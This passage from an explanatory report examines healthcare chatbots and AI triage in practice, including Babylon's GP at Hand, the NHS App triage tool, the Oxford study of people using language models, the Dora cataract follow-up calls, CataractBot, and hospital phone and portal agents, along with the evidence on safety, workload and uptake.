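Patients who joined GP at Hand had to leave their previous practice, and this affected how the NHS divided its money. An English practice receives an annual sum for each registered patient, however often that patient makes an appointment. The Carr-Hill formula adjusts the payment for age, sex and other signs of need, but only approximately. Practices therefore rely on the payments for healthy patients, who rarely come in, to help fund care for those who need a lot of it.

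Suppose 1,000 healthy young adults leave a practice that received £80 a year for each of them and spent £50. The practice loses £80,000 a year but saves only £50,000, so it has £30,000 less for its remaining patients. These amounts are invented, but an evaluation by the research company Ipsos MORI found that GP at Hand's patients tended to be younger, healthier and more affluent than the general population. An app-based practice appeals to such patients, so Babylon did not have to turn anyone away to get this mix.

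The NHS body for Hammersmith and Fulham, where the practice was based, had to fund hospital care for all the practice's patients, including those who lived elsewhere in London. This put it in financial difficulty, and the NHS had to reallocate millions of pounds.

A pilot that measured only patient satisfaction would have missed all of this. People who registered with GP at Hand may well have received better service, but some of the cost fell on patients at other practices who had never used the app.

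### Why wide use did not make Babylon last

The same payment system created a problem for Babylon because when a patient books an extra video appointment, the practice pays for a doctor's time but receives no more income. Easy access attracted patients but also encouraged them to use the service more. The company could have made this work if its software had replaced enough appointments, but there is little evidence that it did.

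Babylon took on a similar risk in the United States, where it accepted fixed payments to manage people's care and had to cover much of their medical costs. Its revenue grew from $323 million in 2021 to about $1.1 billion in 2022, but it lost $221 million that year. Such revenue can grow quickly without making a company more secure, because the medical costs grow with it.

The number of people "covered" was also a poor measure of use. In 2021 Babylon reported covering 4.3 million people worldwide and providing 4,000 clinical consultations a day, which is about one consultation per person every three years.

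Babylon's American business filed for bankruptcy in August 2023, and its British business went into administration within weeks. The two public services that depended on Babylon had different outcomes.

In Rwanda, Babylon ran a service called Babyl, which let people use a basic phone to arrange a call with a nurse or doctor. In March 2020, the company signed a ten-year contract with the national health insurance scheme, which covers more than 90% of the population. About 30% of adults had already registered with Babyl. The service worked on basic phones and had a long contract with a government partner, but it still depended on money and management from London. When it closed, 2.8 million people were at risk of losing access to care.

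GP at Hand survived because the NHS still needed someone to look after the practice's patients and kept paying for their care. Another company, eMed, took it over. The practice had become part of routine care, but it did not depend on the chatbot that had made it famous. By April 2026, it was using a different triage product, Smart Triage from the British company Rapid Health, according to Health Tech World's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*.

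### The triage tool in the NHS App

In July 2026, NHS England announced that it would speed up the rollout of its own AI triage tool. The tool works through the NHS App, which patients in England already use for tasks such as ordering prescriptions. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* gives its name as "My NHS GP".

The tool asks patients about their health problem and adapts its later questions to their answers. It may also ask for photographs. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool then directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an accident and emergency (A&E) department, a community service or self-care advice, or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities.

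HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026) describes a slightly different process, in which the tool writes a summary, a clinician reviews it, and the practice then contacts the patient by phone or text message. It is therefore unclear whether a clinician checks every case, even when the tool sends the patient to a pharmacy. This matters a great deal for safety, because without that check the tool is making triage decisions itself. If a clinician does read every summary, the tool is similar to Limbic Access.

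NHS England did not name the supplier or the type of model in its announcement. Its description of questions that adapt to earlier answers could fit a decision tree, a probabilistic network like Babylon's or a large language model. Shaw and colleagues observe that such systems often combine machine learning with fixed clinical rules. Until NHS England publishes more, outsiders cannot tell how simple the dialogue is or what kinds of mistakes to expect, although the task is clearly broad.

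### What the Sussex trial measured

NHS England based its decision on a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients at four sites. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, while patient satisfaction held steady. NHS England plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients within 12 months, starting in London, and to all users of the app by April 2028.

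A shorter phone queue helps anyone who has to call at 8 a.m. for an appointment, but it does not mean the practice has less work. If 29 of every 100 callers switch to the app, the practice still has 100 requests to deal with. If the app also attracts 20 people who would otherwise have waited to see if they got better, the practice has 120.

Pulse points out that NHS England has not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand simply moved from the phone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload fell. NHS England has also not reported how often the tool sent people to the wrong service. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) notes that the 29% figure had not been independently published.

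There is some evidence from Smart Triage that online triage can reduce phone calls to GP practices. The NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* reports that, before the product was available in the app, practices using it had 47% fewer calls at peak times and average waits for an appointment fell from 11 days to 3. Part of the evidence comes from an independent evaluation by a regional NHS innovation body.

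The announcement also credits Smart Triage with a 26% rise in clinician satisfaction and 33% more positive feedback from patients, but none of these figures measures safety. GP at Hand's chief medical officer attributes the same two numbers to his own practice, so they may not hold for practices in general.

### Objections and unfinished checks

The Health Foundation, a British health charity and think tank, found in a survey that only 49% of the public would be willing to use My NHS GP. Its deputy director of policy, Tim Horton, urged the NHS to monitor uptake and make sure the tool works for everyone. He also warned that without a long-term AI strategy, the NHS risked adopting the technology piecemeal and struggling to gain much from it.

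The tool could still succeed if many patients are unwilling to use it, because they will still be able to phone or visit their practice. But if confident smartphone users move to the app and get quicker replies, older or disabled patients could wait longer. Shaw and colleagues report that even confident users struggle with forms that time out or follow illogical decision trees. They also warn that digital systems can save time at one step while creating hidden work at another, such as sorting and redirecting online requests.

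Monitoring will also cost money. Health minister Zubir Ahmed (2025) told Parliament the tool would follow stringent clinical safety standards. Three months later, in January 2026, he said the government had not yet estimated the resources needed for continuous monitoring.

The law could also delay the plan. Patient Safety Learning's *‘Innovation freeze’ threatening NHSE AI plans* (2026) summarises a warning in NHS England's risk register. New medical device rules are due in 2027, and NHS England has to meet them as a manufacturer because it develops some of its own software. If it cannot, it may be unable to lawfully introduce new or updated AI devices from spring 2027, in the middle of the London rollout. During a freeze, staff might find a safety fault and be unable to release a corrected version. NHS England says that services already in use comply with current law.

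The University of Oxford and the research institute RAND Europe are running an independent evaluation. Shaw and colleagues are interviewing patients, staff and other experts, holding workshops and reviewing the evidence, and expect to finish by the end of January 2027. Their July 2026 protocol also includes work on how the NHS should evaluate and monitor AI triage. This should help with the national rollout, but the study is not designed to measure how many patients the tool misdirects. As of early December 2026, NHS England does not appear to have published any results from London.

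### The Oxford study of people using language models

Just under one in ten people already use AI for health purposes, according to a survey estimate cited in *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a UK government summary. Policy Connect's *AI assisted triage tools* links this use to waits of one to three weeks for a non-urgent GP appointment, and suggests that an NHS tool might draw people away from unregulated chatbots.

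General-purpose chatbots do well on medical exams, which could lead people to draw the same inference that Babylon drew from its exam score in 2018. A team led by the University of Oxford tested that inference with members of the public and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people took part online.

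Doctors wrote detailed scenarios for the participants to imagine themselves in. In one, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. In another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to A&E. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a language model and the others to rely on their usual methods, such as a web search or their own judgement.

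The people with a language model made no better decisions than the people without one, although the models had performed well on standard tests of medical knowledge. This contrast is the central finding in the university's account, which does not give exact scores or name the models.

The researchers found that the exchange broke down in three ways. Participants often didn't know what to tell the model. The person with the headache might describe the pain but leave out how suddenly it began, which is one of the most important clues to bleeding in the brain. The models also gave very different answers to slightly different wordings of a question. And they often mixed good advice with bad, leaving participants to tell them apart.

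According to Nature Asia (2026), the team read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave incomplete or incorrect information and the models sometimes generated misleading or incorrect statements. The team concluded that current models were not ready for direct patient care.

The study is limited because its participants were reading about symptoms rather than having them. A real patient can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover, but may also be frightened, in pain or in a hurry. It is hard to say whether these differences would make the results better or worse.

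Newer models may also do better than the ones in the study, all of which predate February 2026. A model that asks good questions without prompting would help with the first problem, and a more consistent one would help with the second. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three more recent models on patients' questions about breathing problems, assessing whether the answers were accurate, safe and consistent when the questions were repeated. But no patients took part in the conversations, so we can't tell from this test whether people now get better results.

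The Oxford findings apply only partly to the NHS App. Participants in the study had to decide what to tell a general-purpose chatbot, whereas a triage tool asks the questions, so patients don't have to know in advance which details matter. This is a good argument for structured dialogue, whether the questions come from a script or a model. But Babylon's checker also asked questions, and people can still misread a question or ignore the advice.

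### From test scores to a pilot

Exam questions and written cases are a reasonable first test, since a program that fails them is unlikely to be safe with patients, but passing them is not enough to justify a pilot in which patients act on the advice. The Oxford design is an affordable intermediate step. Researchers give ordinary people the tool and written scenarios, then compare their decisions with those of people using the current service. This can reveal many of the problems before anyone is at risk.

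The next step could be a silent trial with real patients. They would answer the tool's questions and then be triaged as usual by staff who could not see its recommendation. Researchers could compare the two decisions and examine any case in which the tool recommended less urgent care. This would have been a much harder test for Babylon than one in which doctors played the patients.

Even a well-run pilot at one practice is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. If a tool makes no serious errors in *n* uses, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. So if patients at one practice used a tool 3,000 times without a serious error, the true rate could still be one in 1,000. If 200,000 patients each used the tool twice a year, there could be up to 400 serious errors annually.

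The London rollout is large enough to provide better evidence. NHS England could introduce the tool at practices on different, randomly chosen dates and compare those that have it with those still waiting. The useful outcomes would be total contacts by phone and app, staff time, and how many patients needed emergency care soon after the tool had advised something less urgent. Counting these patients would require linking the app's records to hospital records, because a patient wrongly sent to a pharmacy may next appear in A&E, where staff won't know what the app recommended.

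## Telephone and patient-portal agents in hospitals

Hospital chatbots usually have an easier task than triage tools for the public, which have to handle any complaint from anyone. Hospital staff already know who the patient is, what treatment they have had and what might go wrong. One of the best documented hospital chatbots is Dora, an automated phone call from the Oxford company Ufonia that checks on people after cataract surgery.

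In cataract surgery, a surgeon replaces the eye's clouded lens with an artificial one. Most patients recover without trouble, but a few develop complications that need prompt treatment. Dora is a simple telephone agent that follows a script, uses an ordinary phone call and does one narrow job.

### A Dora call, step by step

*Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2022, two NHS trusts in Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire made Dora, an autonomous AI assistant, their standard follow-up after routine cataract surgery. A clinician adds the patient to Dora's list, and Dora phones about three weeks after the operation. It confirms the patient's identity and asks about redness, pain, problems with vision, flashing lights and floaters (specks that drift across the field of vision). The patient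 can then ask questions and, if relevant, give a preference about surgery on the second eye.

*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* (Wanten, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) explains how the program handles an answer. Suppose a patient replies, "It's a bit bloodshot." Software transcribes the speech, and a classifier matches the words to one of a fixed set of meanings, such as "red eye", and scores how certain the match is. If the score is too low, the program asks the patient to repeat or rephrase the answer, up to twice. If the answer is still unclear, or the patient asks something the program cannot answer, the outcome is automatically "potential concerns". Fixed rules make sure the call covers every symptom.

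Ufonia's own staff check some of the calls (at least 10% at the time of the evaluation) and can change the outcome before a summary reaches the hospital. A hospital clinician then reads the summary. Patients with no concerns are discharged or join the waiting list for surgery on their second eye. A clinician phones the others within 48 hours.

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| On the list for a call | 1,636 |
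| Eligible | 1,580 |
| Answered | 1,358 |
| Completed the call | 1,213 |
| No concerns | 767 |
| Potential concerns | 446 |

The published summary emphasises that 63% of people who completed the call had no concerns. As a share of everyone eligible, the figure is 49%, because 222 people did not answer and 145 did not finish. (The abstract gives 1,269 completed calls, but the detailed results give 1,213, which fits the 63%.)

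### Agreement with clinicians

An earlier trial recruited 225 patients in London and Oxford, according to Optician's *AI tool frees up clinicians’ time*. An ophthalmologist listened to each call and made a separate judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a November 2026 review, reports that Dora flagged 94% of the patients the doctors thought needed more attention (its sensitivity) and cleared 86% of the rest (its specificity). The review concludes that these results support further evaluation but do not show that Dora can replace conventional visits everywhere.

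The trial measured whether the program and a doctor drew the same conclusion from the same conversation. But a conversation may not reveal what is wrong with an eye, a possibility that Wanten and colleagues also tested. In their study, 105 patients in Maastricht received Dutch-language Dora calls one and four weeks after surgery, on top of their normal care.

A clinician who listened to recordings of the first calls agreed with Dora on the outcome in 88% of cases. But when clinicians phoned patients separately, they had concerns about only one, while Dora had flagged 51 of 87. The reported sensitivity of 100% for these calls is based on that single patient.

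The patients also had an eye examination at four weeks, and doctors found that four whom Dora had cleared needed a change in treatment. Three had no symptoms, and their eye inflammation was visible only under a special microscope, so a nurse on the phone would probably have missed it too. The fourth had double vision that came from the other eye. These misses resulted more from the limits of a phone call, which doesn't allow an eye examination, than from Dora's script.

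The dialogue caused a different mistake. Two patients correctly said in their first calls that they had floaters, but the program failed to register their answers. It repeated the question, following a rule meant to make the answers more accurate. Both patients then answered no, and the program recorded that they had no floaters.

### Missed cases in routine use

In the English evaluation, four of the 767 patients with no concerns (0.5%) needed an unexpected change in treatment or extra appointments within two weeks. The abstract's figure of 0.3% covers only the two who came back without an appointment.

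One of those two patients had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye. Dora had flagged the call after the patient asked about sensitivity to light, but a Ufonia employee changed the outcome to "no concerns", so the human check made the result less safe. Ufonia has since updated its training for checkers and is adding automated safety checks.

Other problems appeared later. The most common was swelling at the centre of the retina, which typically develops four to six weeks after surgery, after the three-week call. Higham and colleagues suggest a second call at six weeks, which would take little staff time. Their count of complications may be too low, because it depended on patients returning to the hospital that operated on them.

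Only 75 of the 446 patients Dora flagged (17%) turned out to need a change in their care, so clinicians made about six calls for each patient they could help. Such cautious flagging is reasonable if the calls are short, but it limits the savings.

Higham and colleagues report that 78% of white patients completed the call, compared with 63% of Asian patients. They found no significant difference in completion between ethnic groups, but their test covered four ethnic groups and three outcomes at once, and there were only 64 Asian patients. A direct comparison of completion among white and Asian patients gives a p-value of about 0.005, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. This comparison overstates the strength of the evidence because it was chosen after the fact for having the widest gap, but the trusts would be wise to check whether the gap persists.

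The trusts also excluded people who could not hold a phone conversation in English. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes plans for a ten-language trial at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. A language model will conduct the conversation, but fixed rules will still determine whether a clinician needs to review the patient. Seven Turkish speakers who listened to a sample call found the idea acceptable under conditions that included advance notice, proof of who was calling and a clinician for anything complicated.

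The Dutch team had taken a simpler approach, using software to translate each patient's answer into English and Dora's reply into Dutch. Dora has only a limited number of sentences, so a bilingual clinician could check the translation of every one, which nobody could do for a language model in ten languages.

### Cost and spread

Imperial College Healthcare's *Artificial intelligence can enhance patient care after cataract surgery* estimates that Dora saves around £35 per patient compared with standard care. The NHS carries out more than 400,000 cataract operations a year, so savings could in theory reach £14 million a year. But this assumes that a clinician would otherwise follow up every patient. After uncomplicated surgery, hospitals increasingly give patients a list of warning signs instead of a follow-up appointment. At such a hospital, Dora would be an extra cost, though it might catch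 some complications sooner.

The two trusts followed up patients differently before they used Dora. In Buckinghamshire, a nurse or doctor phoned every patient. With Dora, 437 of 949 eligible patients needed no such call, so clinicians made at least 46% fewer calls. In Oxford, about two thirds of patients had previously gone straight to a community optometrist. Clinicians there had to call back 153 patients whom Dora flagged, some of whom would previously have had no hospital follow-up.

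Shorter waits for follow-up calls are another reason for hospitals to keep the program. At Frimley Health, which performs 5,000 cataract operations a year, the wait for a call after surgery had grown from within two weeks to ten weeks. Frimley Health's *Patients loving AI digital assistant Dora* reports that, a month after the launch, the wait was back to two weeks. There was no comparison group, but such a quick change is plausible because the program can call many people at once.

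Chelsea and Westminster Hospital also uses Dora before surgery. In DigitalHealth.London's *Implementing Automated AI-driven Dora Phone Calls to Patients*, a manager describes a large fall in missed appointments and says the hospital can offer places to others when patients tell Dora they no longer want surgery. NHS England's *Using Artificial Intelligence enabled technology to telephone patients* describes a similar service for waiting lists, which texts patients beforehand and tries to call each one up to three times.

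Optician, citing the BBC, reports that nine hospital trusts use Dora and that it made more than 12,000 calls in a year. That is well beyond a pilot, but small compared with the number of cataract operations. Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in Ufonia, the company behind Dora. Nine of the 16 people who wrote the English evaluation worked for the company or held equity or options in it. One of them, Sarah Maling, a Buckinghamshire consultant, told SBRI Healthcare, a funder of NHS innovation, that she could not see how her department would look after its patients without such technology.

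### A scripted chatbot with a randomised trial

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to Dora or ordinary follow-up. A scripted chatbot for hereditary cancer services in the United States has been tested in a randomized trial, which provides stronger evidence. It works with GARDE, software that searches health records for people whose family history suggests an inherited risk of cancer. Those people receive an invitation through the patient portal, and the chatbot explains genetic testing before they decide whether to have it.

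*Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* (Kaphingst et al., 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 3,073 patients at two health systems, in Utah and New York, to either access to a chatbot or the usual invitation to see a genetic counsellor. The two approaches were equivalent in how many patients completed the education before testing and how many went on to have the test.

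The chatbot could therefore achieve the same uptake of testing with less of a counsellor's time. Even a more fluent chatbot could not have replaced GARDE's search of the records, because many of these patients might not have known that they qualified.

### Generated answers that experts check

A script suits genetic education because the hospital decides what to explain, but patients' own questions are harder to anticipate. At Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, researchers tested CataractBot, a WhatsApp chatbot that uses a language model to answer questions about cataract surgery in five languages. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes 24 weeks of use by 318 patients and companions, who sent 1,992 messages.

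The model writes each answer from material that the hospital has approved. The patient receives the answer in about nine seconds, labeled as not yet checked by an expert. The surgeon then marks whether the answer is accurate and complete. If it is not, the surgeon types a correction, and the software sends the patient a revised version. Practical questions, such as those about insurance, go to a hospital coordinator instead. After three hours without a response, the software forwards the question to a second expert. A senior surgeon also selects verified answers to add to the approved material.

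Experts judged 84.5% of the medical answers and 69.5% of the practical ones accurate and complete. Many of the rest were "I don't know". Sachdeva and colleagues found invented information in only five cases. In one, somebody typed "Reports?" and the chatbot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports, which it had no way to check. The share of satisfactory answers rose from 66% in the first four weeks of the study to 85% in the last four, as the approved material grew.

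This is a more thorough check than most generative chatbots get, but the patient sees the answer before the expert does and could act on a mistake before it is corrected. The experts also often overlooked questions about an individual patient, such as the right blood sugar level before surgery, even though these are the questions for which a patient most needs a doctor. Correcting these answers would not improve the shared material or save the experts work later.

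The workload would also grow with use. Participants asked between five and six questions each on average, so 10,000 users a year would generate about 155 answers a day for experts to check. The hospital could reduce the workload by checking only new or uncertain answers, but that would give up the main safeguard. The Bangalore deployment involved five doctors and two coordinators and was still a study, so it does not show that a hospital would pay for this much checking indefinitely.

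### Duke's phone agent

In the United States, hospitals are expanding such systems with much less published evidence. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that Duke is introducing an AI voice agent at all eight of its North Carolina sites. In a pilot, the agent cut the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses by nearly two thirds.

Suppose 90 of every 100 callers used to go straight to a nurse and 30 now do. If the other 60 want prescriptions or appointments, the agent has spared the nurses many interruptions. But if 20 of the 60 have symptoms and reach a nurse an hour later, the agent has saved less work and delayed their care. Such a delay matters in a cancer clinic because a fever during chemotherapy can be an emergency. Duke does not appear to have published results on how quickly urgent callers reached a nurse or how many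 callers the agent sent to the wrong place.

AJMC (2026) describes a similar agent, Kathy, which answers a cancer practice's phone when staff are busy or at lunch. It identifies the caller, asks follow-up questions and writes a ticket for staff. When the caller in a live demonstration mentioned vomiting, Kathy immediately passed the call to a nurse. The demonstration does not show how often Kathy would do this if a patient described the same symptom less clearly.

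Falling call numbers can also be a bad sign. *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026) reports that UK patients complain an AI receptionist cannot understand them, and that some have skipped seeing a doctor as a result. If Duke counted only the calls that reached nurses, a drop caused by patients giving up would look like a success.

### PatientGPT and the New Brunswick care apps

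Other hospitals are putting chatbots inside software that patients already use. PatientGPT, from the American company K Health, works within MyChart, a portal where patients can see their records and book appointments. According to *Novant Health Partners with K Health* (Pennic, 2026), the chatbot checks a patient's answers against their medical history, medicines and test results and sends the doctor a summary before a video appointment. If the answers suggest something serious, it connects the patient to a clinician.

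The Oxford researchers found that people using general-purpose chatbots often left out important facts. Access to patient records could help with this. If a patient on blood thinners asks which painkiller to take, PatientGPT can find the prescription even if the patient doesn't mention it. The benefit depends on the record being accurate and the model using it correctly.

Neither Novant Health's announcement in July 2026 nor Atlantic Health's in August reported how well PatientGPT does this. *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart* (Pennic, 2026) describes Atlantic's version as an initial "beta phase" that will expand across northern and central New Jersey. The 7.5 million people in the announcement are the region's population, and far fewer may have used PatientGPT.

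Two health networks in New Brunswick, Canada, Horizon and Vitalité, announced a more limited tool called Seamless Answers in October 2026. It is part of an app that guides patients through operations and other care. EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Health Networks Add AI Answers to Patient Care Apps* explains that Horizon's version draws on the app company's education library and refers patients to their care team if a question falls outside it. Vitalité's version uses material that its clinicians have approved and links each answer to its source.

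Vitalité reports that 65% of questions came outside office hours, which suggests that the tool meets a need. Both networks report that 94% of users found it useful, but neither said how many people that figure is based on. Horizon's figure of 7,700 sign-ups since 2023 is for the whole app, which is older than the tool. EconoTimes points out that neither announcement included results on accuracy or safety. Approved sources make errors easier to trace, but a model can still choose the wrong passage or leave out a warning.

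### What clinicians want and fear

In 2021, MacNeill and colleagues interviewed 24 Canadian doctors, nurses and mental health professionals for *Health Professionals’ Views on the Use of Conversational Agents for Health Care* (2024). The interviewees hoped chatbots would take over routine screening, education and support between appointments, leaving them more time for patients with greater needs. They also wanted a say in the chatbots' design.

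The doctors worried mostly about extra work. They expected patients to ask them about the chatbots, so they would have to learn how each one worked. One doctor imagined having to read the previous day's reports "every day at three". Another feared that patients who relied on a chatbot would come in later and sicker, and so take more time to treat.

*Physicians’ expectations of the use of conversational agents in healthcare* (Wutz, Söling and Köberlein-Neu, 2026) interviewed 16 German physicians, who also wanted to save time, especially on administration. They worried about legal liability, privacy and chatbots that could not exchange data with their existing systems. Only one of the Germans had used a medical chatbot, and only two of the Canadians had used one for health care, so both studies mostly record expectations.

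Evidence from actual use suggests that the fear of extra work is partly justified. Since May 2024, nurses at the Charité hospital in Berlin have routinely used software that suggests messages to kidney transplant patients. The software is not a chatbot, because nurses decide whether to send each message. Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) analysed 22,157 of its suggestions in *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation*.

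| Type of message | Suggestions | Sent, with or without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder of an appointment | 4,949 | 97.8% |
| Reminder to send missing measurements | 14,240 | 79.9% |
| Query about an abnormal value | 2,968 | 20.4% |

After the software arrived, messages from staff rose from fewer than 200 a month to more than 1,000. Each message took less effort, and patients probably benefited from more reminders, but a team of three nurses had to approve the messages. The nurses rejected most of the suggestions about abnormal values, which are often the most important kind. They reworded about a fifth of the ones they did send, for example to mention an earlier phone call or to request findings from another doctor. Several of these changes drew on knowledge of the patient that the software lacked.

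### Records, escalation and staff time

Dora entered routine care with very little integration. *Investigating the Impact of Automation on the Health Care Workforce* describes how staff add patients to a list and receive a fixed report, usually as a PDF, without learning a new system. This works because each short report leads to one decision about one patient. By 2026, Ufonia was still exploring a direct connection to hospital records.

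Closer integration is necessary when the advice depends on the patient's current condition. The Charité software works from a copy of the records that updates at 4 a.m., so it can suggest reminding a patient to send a measurement that the patient already sent at breakfast. Nurses can spot the mistake, but doing so wastes their time. In June 2025, the software was unavailable for several days because somebody had to renew its access to a server. A research team might tolerate such an outage in a pilot, but a hospital that depends on the software needs a technician and a backup plan.

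Escalation also takes staff time, and a program that escalates readily can use up the time it was supposed to save. Clinicians can fit Dora's call-backs into a normal working day because patients can wait up to 48 hours for them. A cancer triage line needs faster responses, so if Duke's agent identifies urgent callers at night, a nurse has to be on duty to take the calls. The hospital therefore cannot cut staff in proportion to the fall in calls.

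A hospital is more likely to keep a program if the people who do the extra work also see the benefit. Buckinghamshire's eye clinic made its own follow-up calls, so it benefited when the telephone agent Dora took over nearly half of them. In Singapore, a WhatsApp chatbot called CHAMP reminds patients to measure their blood pressure, advises them on abnormal readings and sends the results to a dashboard for clinicians. Martinengo, Ha and colleagues are studying its introduction at seven primary care centres, including whether it fits into staff routines (*Implementation of a Digital Health Intervention (CHAMP) for Self-Monitoring of Hypertension*, 2025). Such a service may benefit patients most while giving busy nurses another screen to check.

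### Do the rollouts refute the claim?

These systems show that hospitals do adopt chatbots, sometimes quickly. The New Brunswick tool reached patients of both networks within months of its launch in spring 2026. Publication can lag well behind adoption. Dora was already standard care at the two English trusts in 2022, but the evaluation did not appear until April 2026, so a review of published studies could have missed it for more than three years.

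But we cannot tell from a list of rollouts, or from the published stage counts, how many other projects failed. There is some evidence that chatbots were still rare in clinics not long ago. Wutz and colleagues contacted 240 German outpatient doctors, as well as hospital directors who could pass on the invitation, hoping to include several doctors with clinical experience of chatbots. They found one and had to change their study design. Their interviews ended in January 2024, before most of the rollouts described here.

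Many of the largest services also do administrative work. Fierce Healthcare's *Cedar’s voice AI agent has handled nearly 400K patient calls* (2026) describes an agent that answers billing questions for more than a dozen American providers. EBO, which works with 19 NHS trusts and other healthcare organisations, reports more than 300,000 automated conversations in 2025, including 22,000 bookings. These services are in routine use and help patients, but they provide little evidence about the treatment and counselling chatbots that dominate the research literature. Those chatbots can make mistakes, such as missing an infection, that are much harder to correct than a wrong bill.

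The claim that few chatbots reach routine care is therefore out of date if it means that hospitals rarely use them. It remains plausible for chatbots that researchers build and test, because most of the hospital systems came from companies that had customers in mind from the start. Dora is the clearest clinical exception, because it became standard care after a published trial. Duke's agent and PatientGPT are harder to classify until the hospitals have kept paying for them after launch and published what happened to patients who needed urgent help.
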